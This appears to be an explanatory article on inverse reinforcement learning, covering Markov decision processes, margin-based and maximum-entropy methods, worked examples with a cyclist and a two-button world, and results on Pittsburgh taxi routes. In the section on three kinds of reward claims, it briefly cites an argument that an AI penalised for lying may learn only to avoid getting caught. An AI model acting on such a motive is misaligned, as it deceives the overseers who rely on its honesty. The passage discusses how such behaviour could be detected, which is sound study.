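# Inverse reinforcement learning as a way to infer goals from behaviour, in science and in AI safety

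## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent, such as a foraging bee, a commuter or a piece of software, is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The methods produce a reward function, which gives each state, or each action in a state, a number for how much the agent gains there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the reward function and an algorithm finds, by trial and error, behaviour that earns a high reward. IRL is called inverse because it starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Biologists and economists use such methods to explain the behaviour of animals and people, and engineers use them to build machines that adopt a person's aims. AI safety researchers hope to use them to find out what goals a trained system is pursuing.

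### From a reward to behaviour, and back

A cyclist rides home from work every evening. At a fork she can go over the hill, which is steep and quick, or along the river, which is flat and takes twice as long. Most work on IRL describes a situation like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The states are the places she can be, such as the fork, halfway along the river, and home. The actions are her choices in each state. The transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state, and they depend only on her current state and action, not on how she got there. The reward function assigns a numerical reward to each step. The discount factor, between 0 and 1 and usually written γ, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now.

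Her policy is the rule, possibly random, by which she picks an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward she can expect from there onwards, with later rewards discounted. In the notation of Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, a rider who starts in state s₀ can expect

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

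where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in any state. It also helps to have a number for a single choice. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally ever after:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

Here P is the transition probability, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V* is the value under an optimal policy.

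Suppose the cyclist's reward is 10 for getting home, −3 for the hill and −1 for each of the two stretches along the river, and γ is 0.9. She reaches home one step after the hill, so the value of that route is −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6.0. The value of the river route is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, so she takes the river. If she were less patient, with γ at 0.8, the hill would be worth 5.0 and the river 4.6, and she would climb. Finding the best behaviour for a given reward function is the forward problem, which reinforcement learning solves.

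Her neighbour has the inverse problem. He sees her take the river every evening and wants to know how much she minds the hill. Suppose he knows all the other numbers, and call the penalty she puts on the hill c. The river is the better choice when 6.2 is more than 9 − c, so c must be more than 2.8. He can learn only this lower bound, even if he watches the same ride all summer, and it depends on his guess about her patience. If γ is 0.8, the bound rises to 3.4. The central difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning is that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

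The observer has an MDP with the reward function missing, plus a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions that the agent need not have intended as demonstrations. The task is to find the reward function that best explains them. The result depends heavily on what the observer takes as known, because the reward, the agent's beliefs about the transitions and the discount factor jointly determine behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a study of professional tennis players that inferred beliefs instead of rewards. Because a server's reward is clear (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it), the researchers could hold it fixed and infer what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances.

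### Where the idea came from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in a short 1998 paper, *Learning agents for uncertain environments*. According to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022), he asked what reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information that reaches it, and a model of its environment. He offered no algorithm. Asking for varying circumstances was sensible, as the example of the neighbour's summer of identical evenings suggests.

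Two years later, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) supplied the first inverse reinforcement learning algorithms for MDPs and gave two reasons for wanting them, one of them scientific. Researchers were already using reinforcement learning to model how animals and people learn; lecture slides from McGill University (2024) mention bee foraging and birdsong. Such a model needs a reward function, and the modeller had usually just assumed one, such as the amount of nectar. But a bee plausibly also cares about flying distance, time, wind and predators, and nobody can work out by reasoning alone how much nectar makes up for how much risk. The same goes for a person weighing pay against free time. Ng and Russell concluded that the weights have to be inferred from observed behaviour.

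An experiment on bumblebees suggests how observation could narrow down such a weight. Popular Science's *Bumblebees carbo-load on the fly* describes a choice between horizontal flowers and vertical ones, which took the bees more time and energy to drink from. When the vertical flowers had much more sugary nectar, the bees fed almost exclusively from them. When the nectar was only slightly more sugary, they went to the horizontal ones. The extra effort mattered more to a bee than the small difference in sugar and less than the large one. These choices put upper and lower bounds on the weight, which the neighbour could not do. The experimenters did not need IRL because they could set the sugar themselves and had only two attributes to consider. The case for IRL is stronger when an animal moves freely and several attributes change together. Biologists have since used it, and Yamaguchi and colleagues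 (2018) set out to derive an animal's strategy from recordings of its behaviour in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*.

The other reason was engineering. Abbeel and Ng's 2011 entry in the *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning* gives the example of driving. A good driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane, frequency of lane changes and distance from the kerb, and a programmer who wants a car to drive well would have to write down all those trade-offs. Arora and Doshi show how this can go wrong for a car joining a motorway. A programmer could give +1 to any action that brings the speeds of two neighbouring cars closer together and −1 to any that drives them apart. This rewards matching the speed of the traffic but ignores the need for a safe gap in front and behind. It may be easier to record competent drivers and infer the trade-offs.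 In an early and well-known success, researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features (measured properties of a state or action) and then trained a remote-controlled helicopter to fly according to them.

Other fields had been doing something similar for decades. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring a shopper's preferences from her purchases. If she buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she prefers the one she bought. This approach, called revealed preference, infers a ranking of options, but its classic form does not model how today's choice changes tomorrow's. In control theory, the study of how to steer machines and processes, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which cost function a given control law would be optimal for, and solved the case with a single input. He started from a known control law, not from observed behaviour. Adams and colleagues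 think that inverse optimal control, the field that grew from his question, has since become almost indistinguishable from IRL.

The method closest to IRL is the structural estimation of dynamic choices in economics. In 1973 Daniel McFadden worked out how to estimate the utilities behind one-off choices that look partly random to an outsider, and in 1987 John Rust extended the method to sequences of choices that affect later ones. Rust inferred a bus-depot manager's costs from the manager's decisions about when to replace engines. Rawat and Rust argue that this literature and IRL had separate origins but now use much the same mathematics. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under a new government policy, while machine-learning researchers mostly want to train an agent. Researchers who use IRL to explain behaviour have aims closer to those of the economists.

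### Explaining an agent and copying it

Someone who only wanted a robot to ride home the way the cyclist does could use imitation learning, which leaves out the reward. In its simplest version, behavioural cloning, the programmer fits a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. The McGill University slides list two early successes, a neural network from 1989 that steered a vehicle and a program from 1992 that learned to fly in a simulator. Behavioural cloning does not assume that the recorded actions serve a goal. It also tends to be faster than IRL, because IRL algorithms often have to solve the forward problem again for each candidate reward.

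Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, justified inferring the reward function by calling it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task." The reward in chess is succinct, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, whereas a policy has to cover every position that can arise on the board. If a short reward function reproduces a long and varied record of behaviour, that is some evidence that it has captured a regularity in the agent.

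However, a reward function is not automatically more compact than the behaviour it is meant to explain. Rawat and Rust describe a trivial way to get a perfect fit, which is to set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. Under the standard model of noisy choice, this reward reproduces the behaviour exactly, but it only restates the policy on a logarithmic scale, so it is no shorter and explains nothing. To get a compact reward, the researcher has to impose a restriction, for example that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features.

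The more important claim is that a reward function transfers to new situations. Suppose the council diverts the river path, so that the ride takes three stretches with a reward of −1 each. If the neighbour has only copied the cyclist's policy ("at the fork, take the river"), he can only predict that she will take the river. With a reward function, he can recalculate. The river is now worth 4.58 and the hill 9 − c. If c is 3, the hill is worth 6.0 and she will switch. But from the old evenings he knows only that c is above 2.8, and if c is 5, the hill is worth 4.0 and she will stay by the river. A reward function therefore lets him make a prediction about the new situation, but that prediction can depend on exactly the part of the reward that her old behaviour left undetermined. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove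 more generally that a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities, or one discount factor, is not guaranteed to be accurate under another, even a very similar one.

Economists still rely on transfer, often because they have no alternative. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust report how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish households' preferences from the way they bought, kept and traded cars under the existing tax, then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results depend on the assumption that households' preferences stay the same when prices change.

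Direct comparisons of the two approaches have given mixed results. Adams and colleagues describe tests by Piot and colleagues in which estimating a reward mostly added error when the true reward was complicated and the environment stayed the same. IRL did better when the true reward was simple, and clearly better when the experimenters changed the transition probabilities. In later work, the same group found that IRL could also do better with complicated rewards if it had a good representation of the reward and the transitions.

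An algorithm can copy an expert's behaviour well without explaining it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used IRL to find a policy and showed that it would perform nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though the algorithm might never recover that function. This is good enough for an engineer who wants to fly a helicopter, but a biologist who wants to know what the bee is after has failed if the inferred reward is wrong, even if the resulting policy performs well.

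### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that an agent has a particular reward function can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is about prediction: the agent behaves as if it were maximising this reward. The cyclist rides as she would if climbing the hill had a reward of −3. This doesn't imply anything about what goes on in her head. She may have weighed the hill against the river once, years ago, and turned towards the river out of habit ever since. The same reward would fit a program that stored only the instruction "river" for the fork and had no number for hills. We can test a predictive claim by predicting behaviour that wasn't used in the inference, preferably in changed conditions. After the diversion, for example, the cyclist could take one road if she rode by habit and another if she weighed the routes again.

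A stronger claim, which biologists often want to make, is that something inside the agent represents the reward and drives its choices. Yamaguchi and colleagues distinguish a mechanistic description from one that merely records behaviour, and they count an animal's strategy as part of the mechanism. Behaviour alone is weak evidence for the stronger claim. Rawat and Rust illustrate this with two standard explanations of why people in the same situation do not always act the same way. In the economists' explanation, each person always takes the option that is best for her at that moment, and seems erratic only because the observer cannot see her passing moods and circumstances. In the explanation common in machine learning, the agent benefits from varying its choices. Both explanations give the same formula for how often each action occurs, so counting actions cannot show which is right. To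 find out, a researcher would have to measure or interfere with whatever produces the choices.

The remaining claim is historical, that somebody trained the agent on this reward. It makes sense for software and for a laboratory animal working for food, but not for a wild bee, because nobody wrote a reward function for it. Where a training reward exists, the experimenter can check the inference against it, but it need not be what the agent ended up pursuing. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on how to choose rewards for AI systems, gives the example of a penalty for lying and stealing. During training this looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying and stealing, and the essay predicts that an AI trained this way will acquire the motive of not getting caught. This is an argument about future systems and has not been tested by experiment. If it is right, an observer who applied IRL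 to the training record would find that both rewards fit equally well. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see what the system does when it can lie without being found out.

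## How is a reward computed when the agent is assumed to act optimally?

The neighbour inferred that the hill's penalty for the cyclist is more than 2.8 by assuming that she takes the better route. Ng and Russell applied the same reasoning to every state and every action at once. If the agent is optimal, each action it passes over gives an inequality that its reward function must satisfy. Many reward functions satisfy all of these inequalities, and the hard part is choosing among them.

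### From optimality to inequalities

Suppose the observer knows the transition probabilities and the agent's whole policy π, meaning what it does in every state, even those it rarely visits. For simplicity, let the reward depend only on the state, so that R is a list of numbers, one per state. Row s of the table P_π gives the probability of moving from state s to each possible next state if the agent follows π. P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a.

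The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. Written for all states together, with I for the identity matrix, this is

V = R + γP_πV, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. Its entry for states s and s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s, with later visits discounted. So the value of a state is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights the observer already knows.

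Now let the agent deviate once, by taking action a in state s and then going back to its policy. It collects R(s) either way, so all that changes is where it lands. The policy is optimal exactly when no such deviation pays in any state:

P_πV ≥ P_aV, for every action a

It may seem that the observer should compare π with every other complete policy, since an agent could do better by changing its behaviour in several states together. A standard result about MDPs makes this unnecessary: if some other policy beats π, then some single deviation from π pays as well. The saving is enormous. A 5 × 5 grid with four actions has 4²⁵ policies, more than a thousand trillion, but only 75 single deviations. Putting the formula for V into the inequality gives Ng and Russell's theorem:

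(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) proves the version in which the reward may also depend on the action. This version has one extra term, for the difference in immediate reward. In both versions, the observer knows everything except R, and each inequality is linear in R.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequalities, because both sides are then zero. Every policy is then optimal, including the observed one. Any other constant reward works too. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one makes the inequalities strict. Skanda Vaidyanath points out in a review of Ng and Russell's paper that this hardly helps, since it rules out zero but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. Dividing a strict solution by a million, for example, gives another strict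 solution.

### Picking one reward

Ng and Russell's answer was to add a preference. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, they looked for one that makes the observed action beat the second-best action by as much as possible, summed over the states, and they subtracted a penalty for large rewards:

maximise Σ_s min_a [(P_π(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_π)⁻¹R] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and to |R(s)| ≤ M in every state

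Here P(s) is the table's row for state s, and the minimum is taken over the actions the agent did not take. Doubling all the rewards doubles the margin, so the bound M is needed to stop the margin growing without limit. The penalty weight λ favours rewards that are zero in most states. The problem is a linear programme, so standard software quickly finds a global optimum.

A world with two states and two buttons is small enough to solve by hand. The left button always leads to state A and the right button to state B, and the agent always presses right. Once in B it stays there, so V(B) = R(B)/(1 − γ), while V(A) = R(A) + γV(B). Pressing right is optimal, in either state, when V(B) is at least V(A). Subtracting one value from the other leaves R(B) − R(A), so the inequalities reduce to

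R(B) ≥ R(A)

The discount factor has dropped out, which makes this observer luckier than the neighbour, whose bound depended on a guess about patience. He has learned which state the agent likes at least as well as the other, and nothing more. The linear programme nevertheless returns two numbers. The margin is R(B) − R(A) in each of the two states, so the programme maximises

2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)

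Raising R(B) by one unit from zero gains 2 and costs λ, and so does lowering R(A) by one unit. If λ is below 2, both changes pay all the way to the bound, and the result is R(B) = M and R(A) = −M. If λ is above 2, neither pays, and the result is zero everywhere. (At exactly 2 there is a tie.)

An observer who sets M to 10 and λ to 1 would report that the agent values B at 10 and A at −10. Only the order of those two numbers comes from the agent. If the observer instead requires all rewards to be at least zero and keeps the same λ, the programme returns 10 for B and 0 for A. The agent's apparent dislike of A disappears, although its behaviour is the same. The margin is a further assumption. An optimal agent would press right every time even if B were better by only a hundredth, so its behaviour gives no reason to think that B is much better than A. Arora and Doshi accordingly describe margin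 methods as introducing a bias into the learned reward.

Larger problems also have a value of λ above which the reward suddenly becomes zero everywhere. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) derive a formula for this value, which gives 2 for the two-button world. They recommend searching for a λ just below it, to get the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. They also show that M affects only the size of the non-zero rewards, not which states get them. The formula makes the choice of λ less arbitrary, but the rewards are still not measurements, since a λ of 1.99 in the two-button world still gives M and −M.

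### How well it did on small worlds

Ng and Russell tried the programme on a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent travels from the bottom left corner to the top right, the only square with a reward. The agent chooses one of the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random one instead. Lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science show the rewards Ng and Russell inferred with λ at 0 and at 1.05, and The Gradient notes that the inferred reward became simpler as the penalty rose. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, the programmer Shaz-5 repeated the test and obtained a reward close to the true one, but gave no figure for how close.

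Zhu and colleagues report results for a 16 × 16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move. The cosine similarity between the inferred and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 means the two are proportional and a random guess scores about 0. The best policy for the inferred reward matched the true optimal policy in 94% of the squares. The calculation took 1.65 seconds.

These tests were about as easy as they could be. The agent was optimal, and the observer knew the transition probabilities and what the agent would do in every square. The true reward in the 5 × 5 grid also suited the penalty on non-zero rewards, because only one square was rewarded. A bee that weighs many small things at once would be a harder subject, because the penalty would push the inferred reward away from the true one.

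Choi and Kim had more success when they added up the margins by which the agent's action beats each of the others than when they used only the smallest margin. Using only the smallest can fail when there are several optimal policies. In an open grid, for example, going up and then right is often exactly as good as going right and then up. The true reward leaves no margin between two such actions, so maximising the smallest margin tends to select a different reward that favours whichever route the agent happened to take.

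### Many states, and only a record to go on

A list with one reward per state is useless when the state is, say, a position and a speed, which can take infinitely many values. Ng and Russell's second algorithm therefore builds the reward from features φ, each with a weight α:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

The value of a policy is also a weighted sum, with the same weights, in which α₁ multiplies the value the policy would have if φ₁ were the whole reward, and likewise for the other features. The inequalities are therefore linear in the weights. There are infinitely many of them, so the algorithm checks only a sample of states. The features may be unable to express any reward that makes the observed policy optimal, so the algorithm allows violations of the inequalities but penalises them by counting a shortfall double in the sum, while a surplus counts once. According to Choi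 and Kim, the factor of 2 was a rule of thumb.

The test was the mountain-car task, a standard problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward was −1 for every step until it arrived. The inference used 26 bell-shaped features of the car's position and ignored its speed. In Shaz-5's replication, the inferred reward had the same structure as the true one. Leaving out speed did no harm because the true reward did not depend on it, but an observer of a real animal would not know in advance what the reward depends on.

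Usually the observer has only recorded trajectories, not the agent's policy. The third algorithm starts with these recordings and one arbitrary policy. It averages over the recordings to estimate how much of each feature the agent collects from the starting state onwards, and does the same for the arbitrary policy. A linear programme then finds the reward weights that maximise the agent's advantage over that policy. The algorithm finds an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list of comparison policies, and looks for new weights under which the agent does better than every policy on the list. It repeats these steps until the agent's advantage over the newest policy is negligible or the observer is satisfied.

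Ng and Russell ran this algorithm on a continuous version of the grid, a unit square in which each move covers 0.2 plus some noise and the reward is 1 in one corner region. Shaz-5 repeated the experiment and got what the programmer calls reasonable solutions. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, judges the algorithm not very practical or efficient, but an important first step. The algorithm must fully solve the forward problem in each round. It also extracts less information from the behaviour than the first algorithm, because it compares the total value of whole policies from the starting state, while the first compares the choices in each state separately.

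### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng took over this loop in 2004 and proved something about it. Their central quantity is the feature expectations of a policy, the discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then the value of the policy is w · μ(π), the sum of each weight times the matching entry of μ(π).

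In the two-button world, say one feature counts time in A and the other counts time in B, γ is 0.9, and the agent starts in A. Always pressing right gives feature expectations of (1, 9), meaning 1 discounted visit to A and 9 to B. Always pressing left gives (10, 0). If the algorithm begins with the policy of always pressing left, it computes the weights, with squares summing to at most 1, under which the demonstrator outscores that policy by the widest margin. These are −0.71 for A and 0.71 for B. The best policy for those weights is always to press right. Its feature expectations match the demonstrator's, so no weights give the demonstrator a higher score than this policy, and the algorithm stops.

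In larger problems the match is only approximate, and the algorithm stops when the remaining margin is below a tolerance ε. It then has a set of policies. The user can inspect them and pick one, or mix them by drawing lots at the start of each run to decide which to follow. A suitable mixture has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. If the demonstrator's true weights are w*, with absolute values adding up to at most 1, then for this mixture

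|w* · μ(π) − w* · μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

So the learned policy earns within ε of what the demonstrator earns. This guarantee doesn't require knowing w*, because the inequality holds for all such weights. For the same reason, the policy's success is no evidence about which weights are the true ones. A demonstrator who valued A at 0.4 and B at 0.6 would press right just as reliably as one who valued them at 0 and 1, and the learned policy would serve both equally well. A mixture of policies explains the behaviour even less, since it can match the demonstrator while each of its component policies is optimal for a different reward.

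Abbeel and Ng also worked out how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of recorded trajectories is at least

(2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k/δ)

The number of trajectories required does not depend on the number of states. With 15 features, a discount factor γ of 0.9, an allowed error ε of a tenth of the highest possible value, and a failure probability δ of 5%, the bound is about 19,000 trajectories. This is a worst case, and the paper's own driving test used one trajectory.

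In that test one of them drove a simulated car along a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned to imitate each style. The weights mostly made intuitive sense. Careful driving produced a negative weight for collisions, and trying to hit as many cars as possible produced a large positive one. Some of the other weights are harder to read as the driver's motives. When he was trying to hit cars, he never left the road on either side, yet the inferred weight was −0.11 for driving off the left side and −0.006 for the right. How often he drove off each side can't explain this nearly twentyfold difference. The weights describe how the demonstrator differs from the policies the algorithm had tried so far, so they depend on where those policies had driven as well as on what he did.

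### One wrong press

So far the agent has made no mistakes. Suppose that in the two-button world it presses right 999 times in state B and then presses left once. If every recorded action is optimal, the 999 presses require R(B) ≥ R(A) and the single press requires R(A) ≥ R(B). The two rewards must then be equal, so the margin is zero whatever their size, and with any penalty the programme returns zero everywhere, losing the evidence from the 999 presses. The result would be the same if the agent had pressed left 500 times, because the inequalities depend only on which actions occurred, not on how often.

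The effect of a mistake can be harder to notice in a larger world. If an agent crossing the grid steps away from the goal in one square, any reward that satisfies the inequalities has to make that step optimal. Unless the programme falls back on a constant reward, it has to assign extra reward to where the agent went by mistake, and the observer may mistake this for one of the agent's real goals.

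An agent can violate the inequalities without making a mistake if its goal changes. Zhu and colleagues simulated a snake on a 48 × 48 grid that chases a reward, which reappears at a random square each time the snake reaches it. Over the whole record, the snake goes left from a square at one time and right at another, and only trivial rewards fit both. They split the record each time the reward moved and applied the inequalities to each piece separately, using only the states the snake had visited in that piece. Over 2,022 actions and 48 moves of the reward, the method found the right square every time and predicted 94% of the actions. But they gave the method the times when the reward moved, which someone recording a mouse would first have to work out from its behaviour.

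Abbeel and Ng's method is much less sensitive to slips. If the agent presses left by mistake on its second press in one run out of a hundred, its average feature expectations move from (1, 9) to about (1.01, 8.99), and the algorithm still chooses to press right. Their guarantee is only that the algorithm will do about as well as the demonstrator, so the demonstrator need not be optimal. However, the weights are no better determined than before.

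Other margin methods allow the inequalities to be violated. Adams and colleagues describe one such method, Ratliff and colleagues' maximum margin planning, which adds a slack variable for each demonstration and penalises its use. In the two-button world, a penalty of C for violating the inequality that comes from the wrong press changes the first part of the objective to (2 − C)(R(B) − R(A)). If C is small, the programme returns M and −M as before, and if C is large, it returns zero. No penalty produces an answer in between, so the method cannot capture that an agent which slips once in a thousand presses probably cares more about the difference between A and B than one which slips every third time. To draw that conclusion, the observer needs an assumption about how often an agent makes mistakes of a given size. One such assumption is the softmax choice rule, under which the agent takes better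 actions exponentially more often but not always.

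## How is a reward estimated from noisy behaviour?

Under the softmax choice rule, the probability that an agent takes action a in state s depends on the action's value, Q(s, a):

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the actions available in s. The temperature τ sets how noisy the choices are. Close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and at a very high temperature it picks almost at random. Comparing two actions gives a simpler formula for the log-odds, which is the logarithm of how many times more often the agent takes a than b:

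log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / τ

An observer who counts how often the agent takes each action can therefore estimate how much better one is than the other, in units of the temperature. This estimate relies on the same kind of mistakes that made the linear programme fail.

This also helps the neighbour, who from river rides alone could conclude only that the hill's penalty c is more than 2.8. If the cyclist climbs the hill one evening in ten, the odds in favour of the river are 9 to 1. At a temperature of 1, the river must then be worth the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, more than the hill. So 6.2 − (9 − c) = 2.2, and c is about 5.0.

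An agent that slips today will also slip tomorrow, so the value of a state has to allow for later slips. The soft Bellman equation does this:

V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/τ), with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For an optimal agent, V(s) would be the largest Q in the state. Here it is a "soft" maximum, which is always slightly higher. With two equally good actions, it exceeds the Q of each by τ log 2, or about 0.69 at a temperature of 1. V and Q depend on each other, so a computer starts from a guess and applies the two formulas in turn until the values stop changing. If γ is below 1, they always converge to the same solution.

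### Eighty-eight presses in a hundred

Suppose the agent in the two-button world presses right, which leads to state B, in 88 of 100 trials. Whichever button it presses, it will face the same two buttons again afterwards, so the only difference between them is the reward of the state where it lands, one step later:

Q(right) − Q(left) = γ(R(B) − R(A))

At a temperature of 1, this difference equals the log-odds, log(88/12) = 1.99. If γ is 0.9, the gap between the rewards is 1.99/0.9 = 2.21. By the same formula, the gap is 7.67 for an agent that slips once in a thousand presses and 0.77 for one that slips once in three.

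A hundred presses are a small sample. The standard error of the log-odds is √(1/88 + 1/12) = 0.31, which gives a 95% interval from 1.39 to 2.60. Dividing both ends by 0.9 gives an interval of about 1.54 to 2.88 for the gap.

The observer has measured only how often the agent presses right, so the estimated gap also depends on assumptions about the agent. One is the discount factor, which dropped out of the inequality R(B) ≥ R(A) but affects the size of the gap. If γ is 0.5, the gap is 3.98, because a less patient agent must care more about B to press right as often. That is well outside the interval, which accounts only for sampling error. A million more presses would narrow the interval but wouldn't show which discount factor is correct. Another assumption is the temperature. If it is 2 and γ is 0.9, the gap doubles to 4.43. The observer has also assumed that the agent knows where the buttons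 lead and that the rewards depend only on the states. An agent that found the right button easier to reach could press it 88 times while caring equally about A and B.

### Choosing the least committed explanation

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at an exponential rule from a different starting point. They wanted to predict taxi drivers' routes. A path through the road network has feature counts f, such as its miles of motorway and number of left turns, and its reward is the weighted sum θ · f. Like Abbeel and Ng, they required the model's average feature counts to match those in the recorded routes. Many probability distributions over paths meet this requirement, and some of them favour one path over another without any basis in the features.

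Their remedy was to choose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P log P, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. To maximise the entropy under the matching requirement, introduce one multiplier θ for each feature and set the derivative with respect to each path's probability to zero. This gives −log P − 1 + θ · f + constant = 0, and therefore

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely.

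The weights that satisfy the matching requirement also make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The log-likelihood of a recorded path is θ · f(path) − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z is the average feature count that the model predicts, so, averaged over the recordings, the gradient is

observed feature counts − expected feature counts

If the drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorway should rise. When transitions are deterministic, the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum, so simple hill-climbing can find the maximum.

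Listing every path would be hopeless, because their number grows exponentially with length. The algorithm instead goes through the states twice in each round:

1. Start with any weights θ.
2. Work backwards from the end of the task, using the soft Bellman equation to get the values and from them the softmax policy.
3. Work forwards from the starting state, following that policy, to find how often the agent should visit each state. Add up the features of those visits.
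4. Change each weight by a small multiple of observed minus expected feature counts.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the two sets of counts agree.

Suppose each trial in the two-button world is a single press that starts in A, with γ at 0.9, and the features count discounted visits to A and B. The observed count for B is 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792. With both rewards at zero, the model presses right half the time, so its expected count for B is 0.45. The difference is 0.342 for B and −0.342 for A. Multiplying by a step size of 2.5 gives R(B) = 0.86 and R(A) = −0.86, a gap of 1.71, at which the model presses right 82% of the time. The next round raises the gap to 1.97, and it then gradually rises to 2.21. The final rewards are 1.11 for B and −1.11 for A. If both had started at 5, they would have ended at 6.11 and 3.89, because the agent's behaviour determines only the gap between them.

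### Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart and colleagues had recordings of 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their model of the Pittsburgh road network had over 300,000 road segments as states and 22 features describing road type, speed, lanes and turns. They fitted the feature weights on a fifth of the usable trips and tried to predict the routes of the other 7,403, given each trip's start and destination.

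The most likely path under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, on average. (This figure is a share of distance, although Rawat and Rust describe it as the share of paths predicted correctly.) In 53.0% of trips, at least nine-tenths of the route matched. On these two measures, predicting the fastest route scored 72.4% and 43.1%, and maximum margin planning scored 75.3% and 46.6%. The weights thus captured something about the drivers beyond travel time, although travel time alone accounted for most of the match. The weights were also easy to interpret, because fixing the speed on interstate highways at 65 miles per hour let the researchers express every penalty in seconds. Each extra road segment carried a penalty of 1.4 seconds.

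Another competing model applied the softmax rule to values that assume the agent will act optimally from then on. It came close, with 77.3% and 50.4%, but it treats branching roads differently. For example, an agent might have three equally good routes from home to work. One splits off at the first junction, and the other two share a road before they separate. With optimal values, the two roads at the first junction have equal value, so the single route has a probability of 50% and each of the others has 25%. With soft values, the shared road is worth log 2 more because it leads to a further choice, so the agent takes it twice as often and each route has a probability of one third.

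Equal shares seem right if the three routes are different, but two of them might differ only in which side of a small square they pass. The maximum-entropy model would still predict twice as many drivers on the road those two share as on the other road. If drivers actually split evenly at the junction, an observer using the model would infer that they dislike the shared road. The inferred weights therefore depend partly on how finely the researcher divides the world into states and actions.

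### When the world is random as well

On a road map, a left turn always leads to the same street, but in other settings actions have uncertain results. For these, the 2008 paper multiplied each path's weight by the probability of its transitions, assuming that the randomness had little effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example in which this method fails badly. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe road, or it can take a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster worth −100 the other half.

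Suppose there is no discounting and the temperature is 1. The safe path has weight e, the lucky shortcut has weight e/2, and the unlucky one has almost none. Under the 2008 formula, the agent therefore takes the shortcut a third of the time, as though it could choose to be lucky in exchange for a small penalty. Because the outcome is actually left to chance, the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, and a softmax agent would almost never take it. The error also distorts inference. An observer who saw an agent take the shortcut a third of the time could conclude from the 2008 formula that the agent strongly wants to avoid the disaster. Under the soft Bellman equation, the same behaviour implies that the disaster's reward is only about −0.4.

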